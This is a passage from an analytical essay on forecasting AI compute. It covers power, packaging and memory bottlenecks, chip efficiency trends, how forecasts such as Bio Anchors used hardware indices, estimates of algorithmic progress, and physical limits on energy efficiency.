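Pilz and colleagues argue more carefully, by extending each trend to 2030. The leading system would then need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts. They estimate that 2 million chips would be between 1% and 27% of that year's production, and companies had already announced spending on the scale of $200 billion. But 9 gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, more than any existing industrial site uses. They conclude that power will probably be the main constraint, although they think 2 gigawatts in 2028 is feasible.

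So far the largest sites have grown faster than this projection, which gave 500,000 H100-equivalents and 600 megawatts for June 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus site had reached 760,000 by late May. By November, Epoch put the largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million, which the projection doesn't reach until the second half of 2027. Power hasn't yet held back the largest sites, though the hard part of the projection, growing from 2 to 9 gigawatts, is still to come.

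Construction times also suggest that the power supply can respond within a few years. Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about 2.1 years; its earlier range for individual sites was 1 to 3.6 years. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from permits or satellite images of land clearing, and the end from the first evidence that the site's total power has reached one gigawatt.

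This method is likely to make power look easier to get than it is. Epoch measures from the start of land clearing, which leaves out the years a company may have already spent waiting for a grid connection. The average also excludes projects that never secured power. When Epoch published its range, some of the build times relied on projected completion dates, including the 12 months that xAI planned for Colossus 2.

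Power plants usually take longer to build than data centres. Epoch AI cites about five years for plants above 3 gigawatts, based on past projects. But it also notes that developers planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027 that nobody had planned in 2021. Power supply can therefore change quite a lot over five years, even if it is nearly fixed within a single year.

Forecasters have much better reason to treat power as fixed in Britain than in the United States. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of US generation and 2.5% of China's, which Epoch calls large but manageable. It would be about 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's.

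### The shortage of packaging and memory

A company can only install as many chips as its scarcest input allows:

chips = the smallest of (power / watts per chip), (packaging / packaging per chip), (memory / memory per chip) and (budget / price per chip)

Efficiency affects only the first of these terms. If another term is smaller, a more efficient chip leaves some power unused but doesn't increase the number of chips.

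In 2025 the scarcest inputs for AI chips seem to have been packaging and memory. TSMC uses an advanced packaging process called CoWoS to join an AI chip's logic dies to its high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. They could have obtained more logic dies by outbidding phone and laptop makers, but they had almost nobody left to outbid for packaging or memory.

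The exact shares are uncertain. Epoch inferred the number of chips from company revenues, and TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so the capacity figure comes from industry analysts. But these errors would have to be very large to close the gap between 12% and 90%. More seriously, a high share doesn't prove a shortage, since a company could use nearly all of a product even if its suppliers could easily make more.

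Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging was the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. That bottleneck eased as TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from about 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 70,000 a month at the end of 2025, and memory then became the tighter limit. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory have effectively sold out, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. Epoch expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

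Efficiency can be misleading when memory supply is the limit. NVIDIA's H200 (an H100 with more memory) has 141 gigabytes of memory, and the B300 has 288. In FP16 the B300 is 2.3 times as fast, so it does 45% more arithmetic per rated watt but only 11% more per gigabyte. If memory makers can supply only a fixed number of gigabytes, putting them in B300s instead of H200s raises total compute by 11%.

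Denser transistors would not have helped in 2025 either, because logic dies weren't scarce. But Rubin will move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and Epoch expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. If that happens, a denser process would allow more chips to be made from each wafer, and density would again help predict how many can be built.

The latest figures show supply rising quickly despite the shortages. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. Their combined computing power doubled, because the newer chips are also faster. These figures cover only one quarter and one product line, so they don't show that the memory shortage is over.

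Money may be the next limit. Epoch reported in June 2026 that capital spending at five of the largest buyers was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. But its August study of Anthropic suggested financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. If money runs short, performance per dollar will be a better index than efficiency.

### When power is fixed and chips are plentiful

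CSIS and Epoch disagree less than they appear to, because power can limit the size of each site, while chip supply is a global limit. A company that can't get enough electricity in Virginia can send its chips to Texas, or even train one model at several sites, as Google and OpenAI reportedly have. But moving chips doesn't relieve a shortage of memory, which limits the total across all sites.

A country with more electricity can still get much less AI compute than another. Based on Epoch's percentages, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, compared with 72% for the United States. US export controls keep the best chips out of China and make it hard for Chinese companies to manufacture their own.

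Less efficient chips explain only part of China's compute deficit. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, a roughly 14-fold gap. Based on Epoch's figures, the Ascend 910C, one of Huawei's main AI chips, does about half as much computing per rated watt as the B200, which would account for only a twofold gap.

Efficiency is a good index of how much compute can be built only while the power supply is nearly fixed and chips are plentiful. An operator replacing old chips at an existing site usually meets both conditions, and a country whose grid has no room for new data centres might too.

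Both conditions could also hold more widely later. If the largest site stopped growing at 2 gigawatts in 2028, it would have about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s that year under Pilz and colleagues' projection. Efficiency gains of 1.34-fold a year would raise that to 5.4 × 10²¹ by 2030, about a quarter of the 2 × 10²² they project if power keeps growing.

Without such a cap, a forecaster needs to estimate power separately. For the next two years or so, satellite images and permits for sites already under construction are probably a better source than any trend line.

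### Why efficiency gains haven't reduced electricity use

AI's electricity use has risen rapidly even though each operation takes less energy. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, or about 88 terawatt-hours a year if they run constantly. In July, Epoch estimated that AI compute draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state. A single chatbot query, however, uses less energy than a microwave in ten seconds.

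*Sustainable Computing* (Bashir, Irwin and colleagues, 2022) describes energy use as the demand for computing divided by its efficiency, so energy use falls only if efficiency grows faster than demand. OpenAI's demand grew much faster than its efficiency. Without the gain in compute per watt since 2023, its fleet at the end of 2025 would have needed about 3.4 gigawatts. It needed 1.9, which was still more than nine times the 2023 figure.

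Efficiency gains used to keep up with growth in computing capacity much more closely than they do now. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency projected that data centres' energy use would double if past trends continued, but later analyses found that it rose only 24% from 2005 to 2010. In the most optimistic estimate that Bashir and colleagues cite, energy use rose just 6% from 2010 to 2018 while capacity grew sixfold. That implies efficiency improved about 5.7-fold, or 24% a year. Much of that improvement came from moving work out of small, wasteful data centres into large cloud facilities, which companies can do only once.

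Efficiency gains can increase demand by making computing cheaper. If demand rises enough to outweigh the energy saved on each operation, total energy use goes up, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%.

Efficiency gains alone probably aren't enough to increase AI's total energy use, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. In Epoch's cost model, doubling efficiency lowers the cost of compute by only 16%. Demand for compute would have to double in response to that 16% cut to keep energy use level, which requires a price elasticity of about 4 (ln 2 / −ln 0.84).

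But new chips usually improve performance per dollar as well. On the earlier price and power figures, going from the H100 to the GB200 cuts total cost per operation by about 40% and energy per operation by a third. A demand elasticity of only about 0.8 would then keep total energy use from falling. Demand has also grown for reasons unrelated to price, as people have found new uses for better models.

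An operator that is short of power won't use less of it after an upgrade. In the one-gigawatt example, replacing the H100s with B200s leaves electricity use unchanged, and the operator sells 59% more computing.

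## How have AI forecasts used these indices, and how have they fared?

The best-known AI forecasts extrapolate performance per dollar, and their hardware assumptions have held up fairly well. Their predicted dates have looked too late, mainly because algorithms improved faster than the forecasters assumed. Energy efficiency appears mostly in comparisons between chips and the human brain, which depend far more on estimates of how much computing the brain does than on any hardware trend. Improvements in energy efficiency account for about a fifth of the growth in frontier training compute, on a log scale.

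### Cotra's bet on performance per dollar

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as "Bio Anchors", uses a five-step method to estimate when someone could afford to train an AI that transforms the economy.

1. Estimate how much computing a human brain does. Cotra used 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.
2. Estimate the training compute for an AI on that scale. The answers ran from about 10²⁴ FLOP, if training resembles one human lifetime, to 10⁵⁰, if it resembles the whole of evolution.
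3. Project how much compute the largest training budget can buy, which is dollars multiplied by FLOP per dollar.
4. Lower the requirement each year to allow for better algorithms.
5. Find the year in which the compute that money can buy meets the requirement.

This calculation includes neither transistor density nor energy efficiency. *Direct Approach interactive model*, a later Epoch AI forecast, has a similar structure, and performance per dollar is one of its four inputs.

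Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years (32% growth a year). In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she kept the growth rate but concluded that the starting figure had been nearly ten times too low. At that rate, a tenfold error equals about eight years of hardware progress.

For 2025, the original assumption gives 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar and the corrected one gives 3.8 × 10¹⁸. Epoch's data-centre model, which counts all costs, puts a GB200 at roughly 1.4 to 2.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. By that estimate, the original figure was too low by a factor of four or five and the corrected one too high by a factor of two or three, though Cotra may have counted costs and utilisation differently than Epoch does.

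Cotra's growth rate for performance per dollar was a little low, since recent estimates are 41% and 49% a year. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* had called a 2.5-year doubling time too optimistic for the next 50 years. Growth in the first few years doesn't support that objection, but the objection mostly concerns later decades.

### Why the date moved by twenty years

The original report's forecast centred on the 2050s. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the hardware correction came last. Her main reason was that AI able to automate most AI research might be enough, because it could speed up everything else.

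*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that the report's inputs were close on spending and performance per dollar but badly wrong on algorithms. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for a given result at a rate equivalent to a 30% annual gain in efficiency. The essay puts the actual gain at 200% a year, which is a tripling.

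Cotra had relied mainly on one study for this input. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the FLOP needed to train an image classifier as accurate as AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times fewer FLOP, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same seven years.

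The 44-fold figure depends on details such as when AlexNet's training is counted as finished. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Cotra slowed the trend further because researchers had been optimising directly for a narrow test and would, Cotra expected, make slower progress on a broad one. The concern was reasonable, but the adjustment increased the forecast's error.

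A simple calculation shows how much each input matters. It assumes that transformative AI needs 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more effective compute than was available in 2020, the gap the essay mentions. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The table assumes constant growth, and its first row uses the 2.5-fold annual growth in an earlier version of a related model, discussed below.

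| Change to the forecast | Growth in effective compute per year | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5× | 2050 |
| Start with 9.4 times as many FLOP per dollar | 2.5× | 2048 |
| Performance per dollar grows 49% a year, not 32% | 2.8× | 2047 |
| Algorithms improve 200% a year, not 30% | 5.8× | 2036 |
| The essay's estimate of actual growth | 10.7× | 2032 |

Correcting either hardware assumption moves the forecast date by two or three years, while correcting the assumption about algorithms moves it by 14. A perfect hardware index would therefore have improved the forecast only slightly. The real model is more complicated, since spending can't keep growing at the same rate for decades, but the inputs would probably still rank in the same order of importance.

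Tom Davidson's related 2023 model added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. John Crox updated it in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025). Crox gives the original estimate of growth in effective compute as about 2.5-fold a year and the newer one as about 12-fold. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth, but it also gives 3.6-fold as the actual growth in physical compute, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

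Davidson's model originally put full automation of the economy at around 2040. Faster growth in compute and algorithms brought that forward to late 2034. Crox's estimate that AI systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks brought the original date forward to 2032 by itself. That estimate is largely a judgement, and it moved the date further than all the measured trends together.

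### Slowing chips as evidence for late AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used transistors, energy efficiency and cost together. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied the probabilities of ten necessary events and got a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. The least likely event, at 16%, was running such a system for under $25 an hour.

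They estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, about 100,000 times Cotra's figure. They multiplied her figure by about 1,000 because a real neuron is far more complex than an artificial one, and by about another 100 because a neuron computes even when it does not fire. If an H100 does 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s and costs $2.50 an hour, one human-equivalent AI would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. Cutting that to $25 requires a reduction of four to five orders of magnitude, and they set the requirement at five or more to leave room for training and robot bodies.

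They expected hardware to supply one or two of those orders of magnitude in 15 years. Performance per dollar had grown about 27% a year, which would give a roughly 38-fold improvement over that period, and they thought chips "are not getting better like they used to". Their evidence was a comparison of NVIDIA's eight-GPU DGX systems.

The comparison measures all three systems in FP16 but mixes dense and sparse arithmetic, a flaw that affects the argument. The A100 system's 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is eight times 624 × 10¹², which is the chip's speed with sparsity. The H100 figure also assumes sparsity. The V100 didn't support sparsity, so its figure is dense. The next table recalculates the first step with dense speeds for both chips.

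| Gain per generation | V100 to A100, as published | V100 to A100, dense | A100 to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s | 5.0× | 2.5× | 3.2× |
| FLOP/s per dollar | 4.1× | 2.0× | 2.1× |
| FLOP/s per watt | 2.7× | 1.3× | 1.8× |
| FLOP/s per transistor | 2.0× | 1.0× | 2.1× |
| Transistors per dollar | 2.1× | 2.1× | 1.0× |

In the published figures, the gain in performance per dollar halves from one generation to the next. On a consistent count, that gain stays level and the gain in performance per watt gets larger. Operations per transistor doubled only from the A100 to the H100, not in both generations as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought. On that count, only the transistor figures slowed, so a forecaster who relied on them would have seen a slowdown that does not appear in dense FLOP per dollar or per joule.

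They broke the H100's gain in speed into 50% more transistors, a 40% faster clock and 50% more operations per transistor per cycle. They expected growth in density and clock speed to slow, and saw the most room for improvement in the third factor, chip design.

In the next generation, from the H100 to the B200, FP16 speed per transistor fell by 12%. At Epoch's prices, performance per dollar still doubled between an H100 bought in 2023 for $30,000 and a GB200 bought in late 2025 for $37,000. Growth of 27% a year would have produced a 1.6- to 1.8-fold increase over two to two and a half years. Transistors per dollar also doubled, after staying flat in the previous generation. NVIDIA's pricing probably explains much of both increases, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suspected it did for the previous generation's result.

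Their hardware forecast was thus slightly pessimistic, but a faster trend doesn't overturn their conclusion. Even 49% annual growth for 15 years gives only about a 400-fold improvement, well short of five orders of magnitude. Hardware alone won't lower the cost enough in time if the brain does 10²¹ FLOP/s and AI needs as much, but if 10¹⁶ FLOP/s is enough, ten H100s could already do it for $25 an hour. Nobody can grade the 0.4% estimate itself before 2043.

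They use energy efficiency to set an upper limit on the computing that $25 an hour can buy. By their figures, an H100 with its cooling and other equipment uses about 10 cents of electricity an hour. So even if the chips were free, $25 an hour could power at most 250 H100s, or 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If efficiency grows 25% a year, the limit would rise to about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 15 years. That is far above Cotra's estimate for the brain but 14 to 140 times below theirs.

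Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered four ways to close the gap: cheaper energy, less energy per transistor, fewer transistors per operation and fewer operations per task. They gave the first two less than a 1% chance of being enough. They were 99% sure that if human-cost AGI arrives by 2043, the main reason will be AI that needs far less compute than the brain. The forecast therefore depends on software much more than a reader would expect from its pages of chip data.

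### Comparing chips with the brain

According to *Moore's Law*, a wiki page that summarises the debate over Cotra's report, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. He extrapolated computers' processing speed to find when it would reach 10¹³ FLOP/s, his estimate for the brain. Computers reached that speed in 2008, two years earlier than he had projected, but human-level AI didn't follow.

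Moravec compared brains and machines by operations per second. Comparisons by operations per joule usually start from the brain's power consumption, roughly 20 watts. If the brain performs N operations per second, its efficiency is N/20 operations per joule. Once chips reach that efficiency, a machine can do as much computing as a brain on the same power. If intelligence is mostly a matter of computing, the machine could then match the brain's abilities.

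The first problem is that N, the computing power needed to match the brain, is uncertain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that Joseph Carlsmith compared four methods of estimating it and arrived at a range of 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. The table starts from the B200's 2.25 × 10¹² FLOP per joule in 2024 and shows when chips would match the brain at two rates of growth.

| Brain's computing speed | FLOP per joule at 20 watts | Year matched at 25% a year | Year matched at 55% a year |
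|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹³ | 2038 | 2031 |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 2048 | 2036 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 2100 | 2062 |

Switching between the slowest and fastest published efficiency trends moves the date by 7 to 38 years, while the choice of N moves it by 31 to 62 years. The calculation leaves out any physical limit on efficiency, which matters most for the last row.

Even a forecaster who knew N exactly would have to justify inferring AI ability from hardware efficiency. The hardware Moravec predicted was ready on time, but nobody knew what program to run on it. Part of the explanation, in Cotra's framework, is that training a system takes vastly more compute than running it. According to the wiki's summary, a program that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s needs about 10³³ FLOP to train.

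Training compute comparable to a brain's isn't sufficient for comparable capability either. A comment under Cotra's 2022 post estimates that a 30-year-old's brain has performed about 10²³ operations, at 10¹⁴ a second for 10⁹ seconds. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3 × 10²³, yet the commenter thought it equivalent to 10% of a human brain at best. The commenter still regards total compute as a good first approximation to capability. A tenfold error is small on a scale that spans dozens of orders of magnitude, but it is too large for dating an event to within a few years.

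AI also doesn't have to match the brain's efficiency to match its abilities. Low efficiency makes a system expensive, but a data centre can use far more than the brain's 20 watts. The one-gigawatt site full of B200s described earlier delivers 5.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about as much computation as half a brain on the highest estimate and 530,000 brains on the lowest.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders somewhat blur this distinction between cost and efficiency. They describe hardware as about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient and less energy-efficient than brains. But on their own numbers, a system doing 10²¹ FLOP/s would draw 1.4 gigawatts, 70 million times as much as a brain, so the gap in energy efficiency is nearly eight orders of magnitude. The system's cost exceeds a human wage by roughly five orders of magnitude, and that is the gap that matters for whether anyone would use it.

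### Cannell's forecast for 2028

In late 2021 Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, made a testable forecast about operations per joule. He gave about a 65% chance that standard GPUs and similar chips would become 10 times as efficient by 2028, and about a 10% chance that they would become 100 times as efficient. He expected better manufacturing to contribute a factor of two to the tenfold gain, and better low-precision matrix units a factor of five.

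Cannell believed that power had already become the main constraint on GPU designers and that operations per joule would largely determine operations per dollar. The writer he was debating replied that hardware still cost considerably more than power and that chips could use extra transistors by running them more slowly. The reply's point about cost has held up so far, since power-related costs are about a third of the total in Epoch's model.

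About four years later, the same writer revisited Cannell's forecast by asking Claude, an AI model, for a rough estimate of progress. The estimate was a 2.9-fold gain in both FP16 and 8-bit arithmetic, which would reach about 8-fold by 2028 if the trend continued. The writer warned that the forecast is hard to grade because chips now devote more of their computing to smaller number formats.

NVIDIA's specifications support the estimate. In FP16, the B200 is 2.9 times as efficient as the A100, the leading chip when Cannell made his forecast. To reach 10 times the A100's efficiency in 2028, chips would have to improve on the B200 by 36% a year, compared with 27% a year between the V100 and the B200. At 25% a year, they would reach about 7 times the A100's efficiency.

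The B200's 9 × 10¹² FLOP per joule in FP4 is already 11.5 times the A100's figure in FP16. Cannell said that most of the gain would come from low-precision units, so his forecast of a tenfold gain arguably came true in 2024. On a stricter reading that compares chips in the same number format, the tenfold gain is a little less likely than not. The 100-fold gain looks out of reach by 2028 by either measure.

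Cannell expected AGI to be reached first on GPUs and similar chips, and he didn't claim that AI required brain-like efficiency. He thought neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons with noisy analogue circuits, might eventually do about 10 times as many operations per joule as the brain, but they would run current AI models poorly.

### How much training compute comes from efficiency?

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training compute is the energy used by the chips multiplied by their FLOP per joule and their utilisation. If efficiency grows 1.4-fold a year and utilisation stays constant, the energy used in a frontier training run must grow 3.6-fold. Efficiency's share on a log scale is

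ln 1.4 / ln 5 = 0.336 / 1.609 = 21%

At the 27% growth seen between the V100 and the B200, the share would be 15%. The rest, at least four-fifths, comes from more chips and longer runs, both of which cost money.

The same growth can also be split into growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. Epoch estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold, which multiply to 5.2-fold. Performance per dollar then accounts for about a quarter of the growth. Adding this quarter to the fifth from energy efficiency would count the same improvements in chips twice.

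Spending drove the previous AI boom even more strongly. OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, doubling about every 3.5 months. *On AI and Compute* cites the researcher Ryan Carey's observation that the compute available per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly. Extrapolating any hardware index would therefore have missed most of that boom.

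### The contribution of better algorithms

Capability depends on software progress as well as training compute. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Epoch AI points out that many disputes about AI, including when AGI will arrive, depend on how fast software is improving. Published estimates of that rate range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

The standard figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that the rate was about fourfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) warns against being reassured by such agreement, because similar estimates can measure quite different things. One threefold estimate it discusses measures the fall in the price of using open models,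 not in the compute needed to train them.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher estimate. It fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, and finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This is the rate for followers reaching a level of capability that others have already reached, and it includes improvements made after the main phase of training. The leaders may advance more slowly because they have no existing model to learn from.

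At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and model size stay fixed. The next table shows how the choice of estimate affects efficiency's share of growth in effective compute, assuming training compute grows fivefold and efficiency grows 1.4-fold.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Efficiency's share |
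|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 16% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 3× | 12% |
| Amodei's guess | 4× | 11% |
| MIRI, catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 6–8% |

The shares assume that algorithms and compute contribute separately, which may be wrong. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the Ho study implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and measured how much worse the models became. These innovations accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, and others described in the literature accounted for less than a further 10-fold gain.

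Much of the rest seems to come from innovations whose benefit grows with compute. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the team's summary, attributes most of the last decade's efficiency gains in pre-training to these innovations. Some apparent algorithmic progress may therefore be a result of larger training runs. If so, hardware contributed more than the table shows, and algorithms would improve more slowly if growth in compute slowed.

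### Capability per watt

To forecast capability per watt, one can combine the two trends. The energy needed to train a model to a fixed capability falls each year by a factor equal to the gain in FLOP per joule times the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If those gains are 1.4-fold and 3-fold, the energy falls 4.2-fold a year, or about 74-fold in three years. With Gundlach's 1.6-fold estimate for algorithms, it falls only about 11-fold in three years. Better chips contribute 2.7-fold over three years in both cases, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the algorithms.

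Energy per completed task is harder to predict, because it also depends on how much the model writes:

energy per task = (joules per token) × (tokens per attempt) × (attempts per success)

Reasoning models use many more tokens because they work through a problem at length before answering. If a new system needed a third of the energy per token but 10 times as many tokens, each attempt at a problem would take about 3.3 times as much energy. The system might still use less energy per success if its predecessor almost always failed. An index of tokens per joule would show a threefold improvement in either case.

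Reasoning models also provide a test of whether efficiency can predict capability. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Chip efficiency kept improving at about its usual rate around that time, with the B200's gain over the H100 slightly smaller than the H100's over the A100.

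### Forecasting with a fixed supply of energy

Efficiency becomes much more informative when the energy supply can't grow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a way to estimate the effect on capability. It concerns the "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that AI can complete half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this horizon, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that growth sped up around 2024.

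In the 2025 model, the time horizon depends on compute and algorithms, and researchers need compute for experiments to improve the algorithms. Slower growth in compute therefore slows both. As a rough illustration, suppose the time horizon grows as a fixed power of compute. If energy stopped growing and only efficiency improved, compute would grow 1.4-fold a year instead of fivefold, and the doubling time would stretch from 7 months to

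7 × (ln 5 / ln 1.4) = 33 months

This estimate would be too pessimistic if AI began to improve its own algorithms without needing more compute, a possibility that the model excludes.

Phones and robots face a stricter energy limit because new power plants can't increase what their batteries supply. They also tend to serve one user at a time, so memory usually limits them more than arithmetic does. If a phone can use 5 watts to run a language model and reads data as efficiently as a B200, at 8 × 10⁹ bytes per joule, it can read 40 billion bytes per second. At 20 tokens per second, that is 2 billion bytes per token, enough for a model with 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each.

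If bytes per joule grow 11% a year, as they have since NVIDIA adopted high-bandwidth memory, the same phone could run a model with about 6.7 billion parameters after five years. A forecaster who used the 25% growth in FLOP per joule would predict 12 billion. Better training could make the smaller model far more capable than today's models of the same size, but the energy trend doesn't measure that improvement.

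## How long can the efficiency trend last?

Conventional chips can probably become about 130 times as energy-efficient at 16-bit arithmetic as Rubin, NVIDIA's leading chip of 2026. That improvement would take about 22 years at 25% annual growth, or 11 years at 55%. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 26-fold to 660-fold, and it excludes the energy used by memory. Physical limits probably won't stop the trend before the mid-2030s, but growth could slow long before chips reach them.

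### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one, and the lost information has to leave the device as heat. The minimum is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, it comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

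An operation that combines two 16-bit numbers into one discards about 16 bits, so Landauer's limit would allow roughly 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. That is about ten million times Rubin's efficiency and would take 72 years to reach at 25% annual growth. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022) calculates that the original Koomey's law would have reached the limit around 2050.

Zhang suggests replacing the constant growth rate with one that declines gradually, so that the logarithm of efficiency grows as t/ln t, where t is the number of years since 1943. A declining rate is sensible, but this one declines too slowly. It falls by about 6% between 2000 and 2026, while Koomey's revised doubling time implies a drop of about 40% around 2000.

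Landauer's limit is too loose for practical forecasts because real chips have to be reliable. A transistor holds its state behind an energy barrier, and random thermal motion can carry it across. For a barrier of height E, the chance of this in each clock cycle is roughly e^(−E/kT). At Landauer's minimum the chance is one half, which makes the bit useless. A chip with 200 billion transistors and a 2-gigahertz clock has about 4 × 10²⁰ chances for error every second. A barrier of 40 kT would still allow about 1,700 errors a second, while one of 100 kT would allow practically none.

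*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the floor for dependable digital logic at about 100 kT per switch, or 0.4 attojoules (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules). In its simulations, the best current transistors use 30 to 50 attojoules per switch. One multiply-and-add takes 0.1 to 5 picojoules in logic alone, because it involves thousands of switches and the wires between them. A useful limit on efficiency therefore has to include the energy used by all those switches and wires.

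### A bound for ordinary chips

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate such a limit for CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly all chips. They split the energy of one operation into a part for switching transistors and a part for charging wires:

energy per FLOP = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

Q is the energy per switch, N is the number of switches per operation, C is a wire's capacitance per metre, L is the average wire length, and V is the voltage. N appears in both terms because each switch charges at least one wire.

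| Parameter | Best case | Worst case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J | Landauer's limit plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches per operation (N) | 30 | 3,000 | A bare 4-bit multiplier, up to one with ten times the circuitry |
| Capacitance per metre (C) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | A tenfold improvement, or none |
| Wire length (L) | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | Five times the future spacing between gates |
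| Voltage (V) | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | Low-voltage research, up to the industry roadmap |

The lower figure for N comes from counting transistors. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 368, which Ho and colleagues reduce to 300 because designers can usually merge some of them. If a tenth of the transistors switch each cycle, one operation takes 30 switches. The upper figure assumes that there are ten times as many transistors, mostly for control circuits, and that nearly all of them switch. The H100 appears to have a similar tenfold overhead.

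With every parameter at the geometric midpoint of its range, switching and wiring each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. To account for uncertainty, Ho and colleagues run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each parameter and calculates the result. The draws are uniform on a logarithmic scale. Capacitance, wire length and voltage may depend on one another in unknown ways, so the simulation also adds correlations of random strength and direction between the parameters, which widens the spread of results.

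The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule in a 4-bit format, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. Ho and colleagues assume that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, and the bound falls to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule. The range within one standard deviation of this bound is 5.9 × 10¹³ to 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule.

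The upper end of the published range for wiring should be ten times higher, given the paper's own parameters. The simulation samples those parameters directly, so the error shouldn't affect the result.

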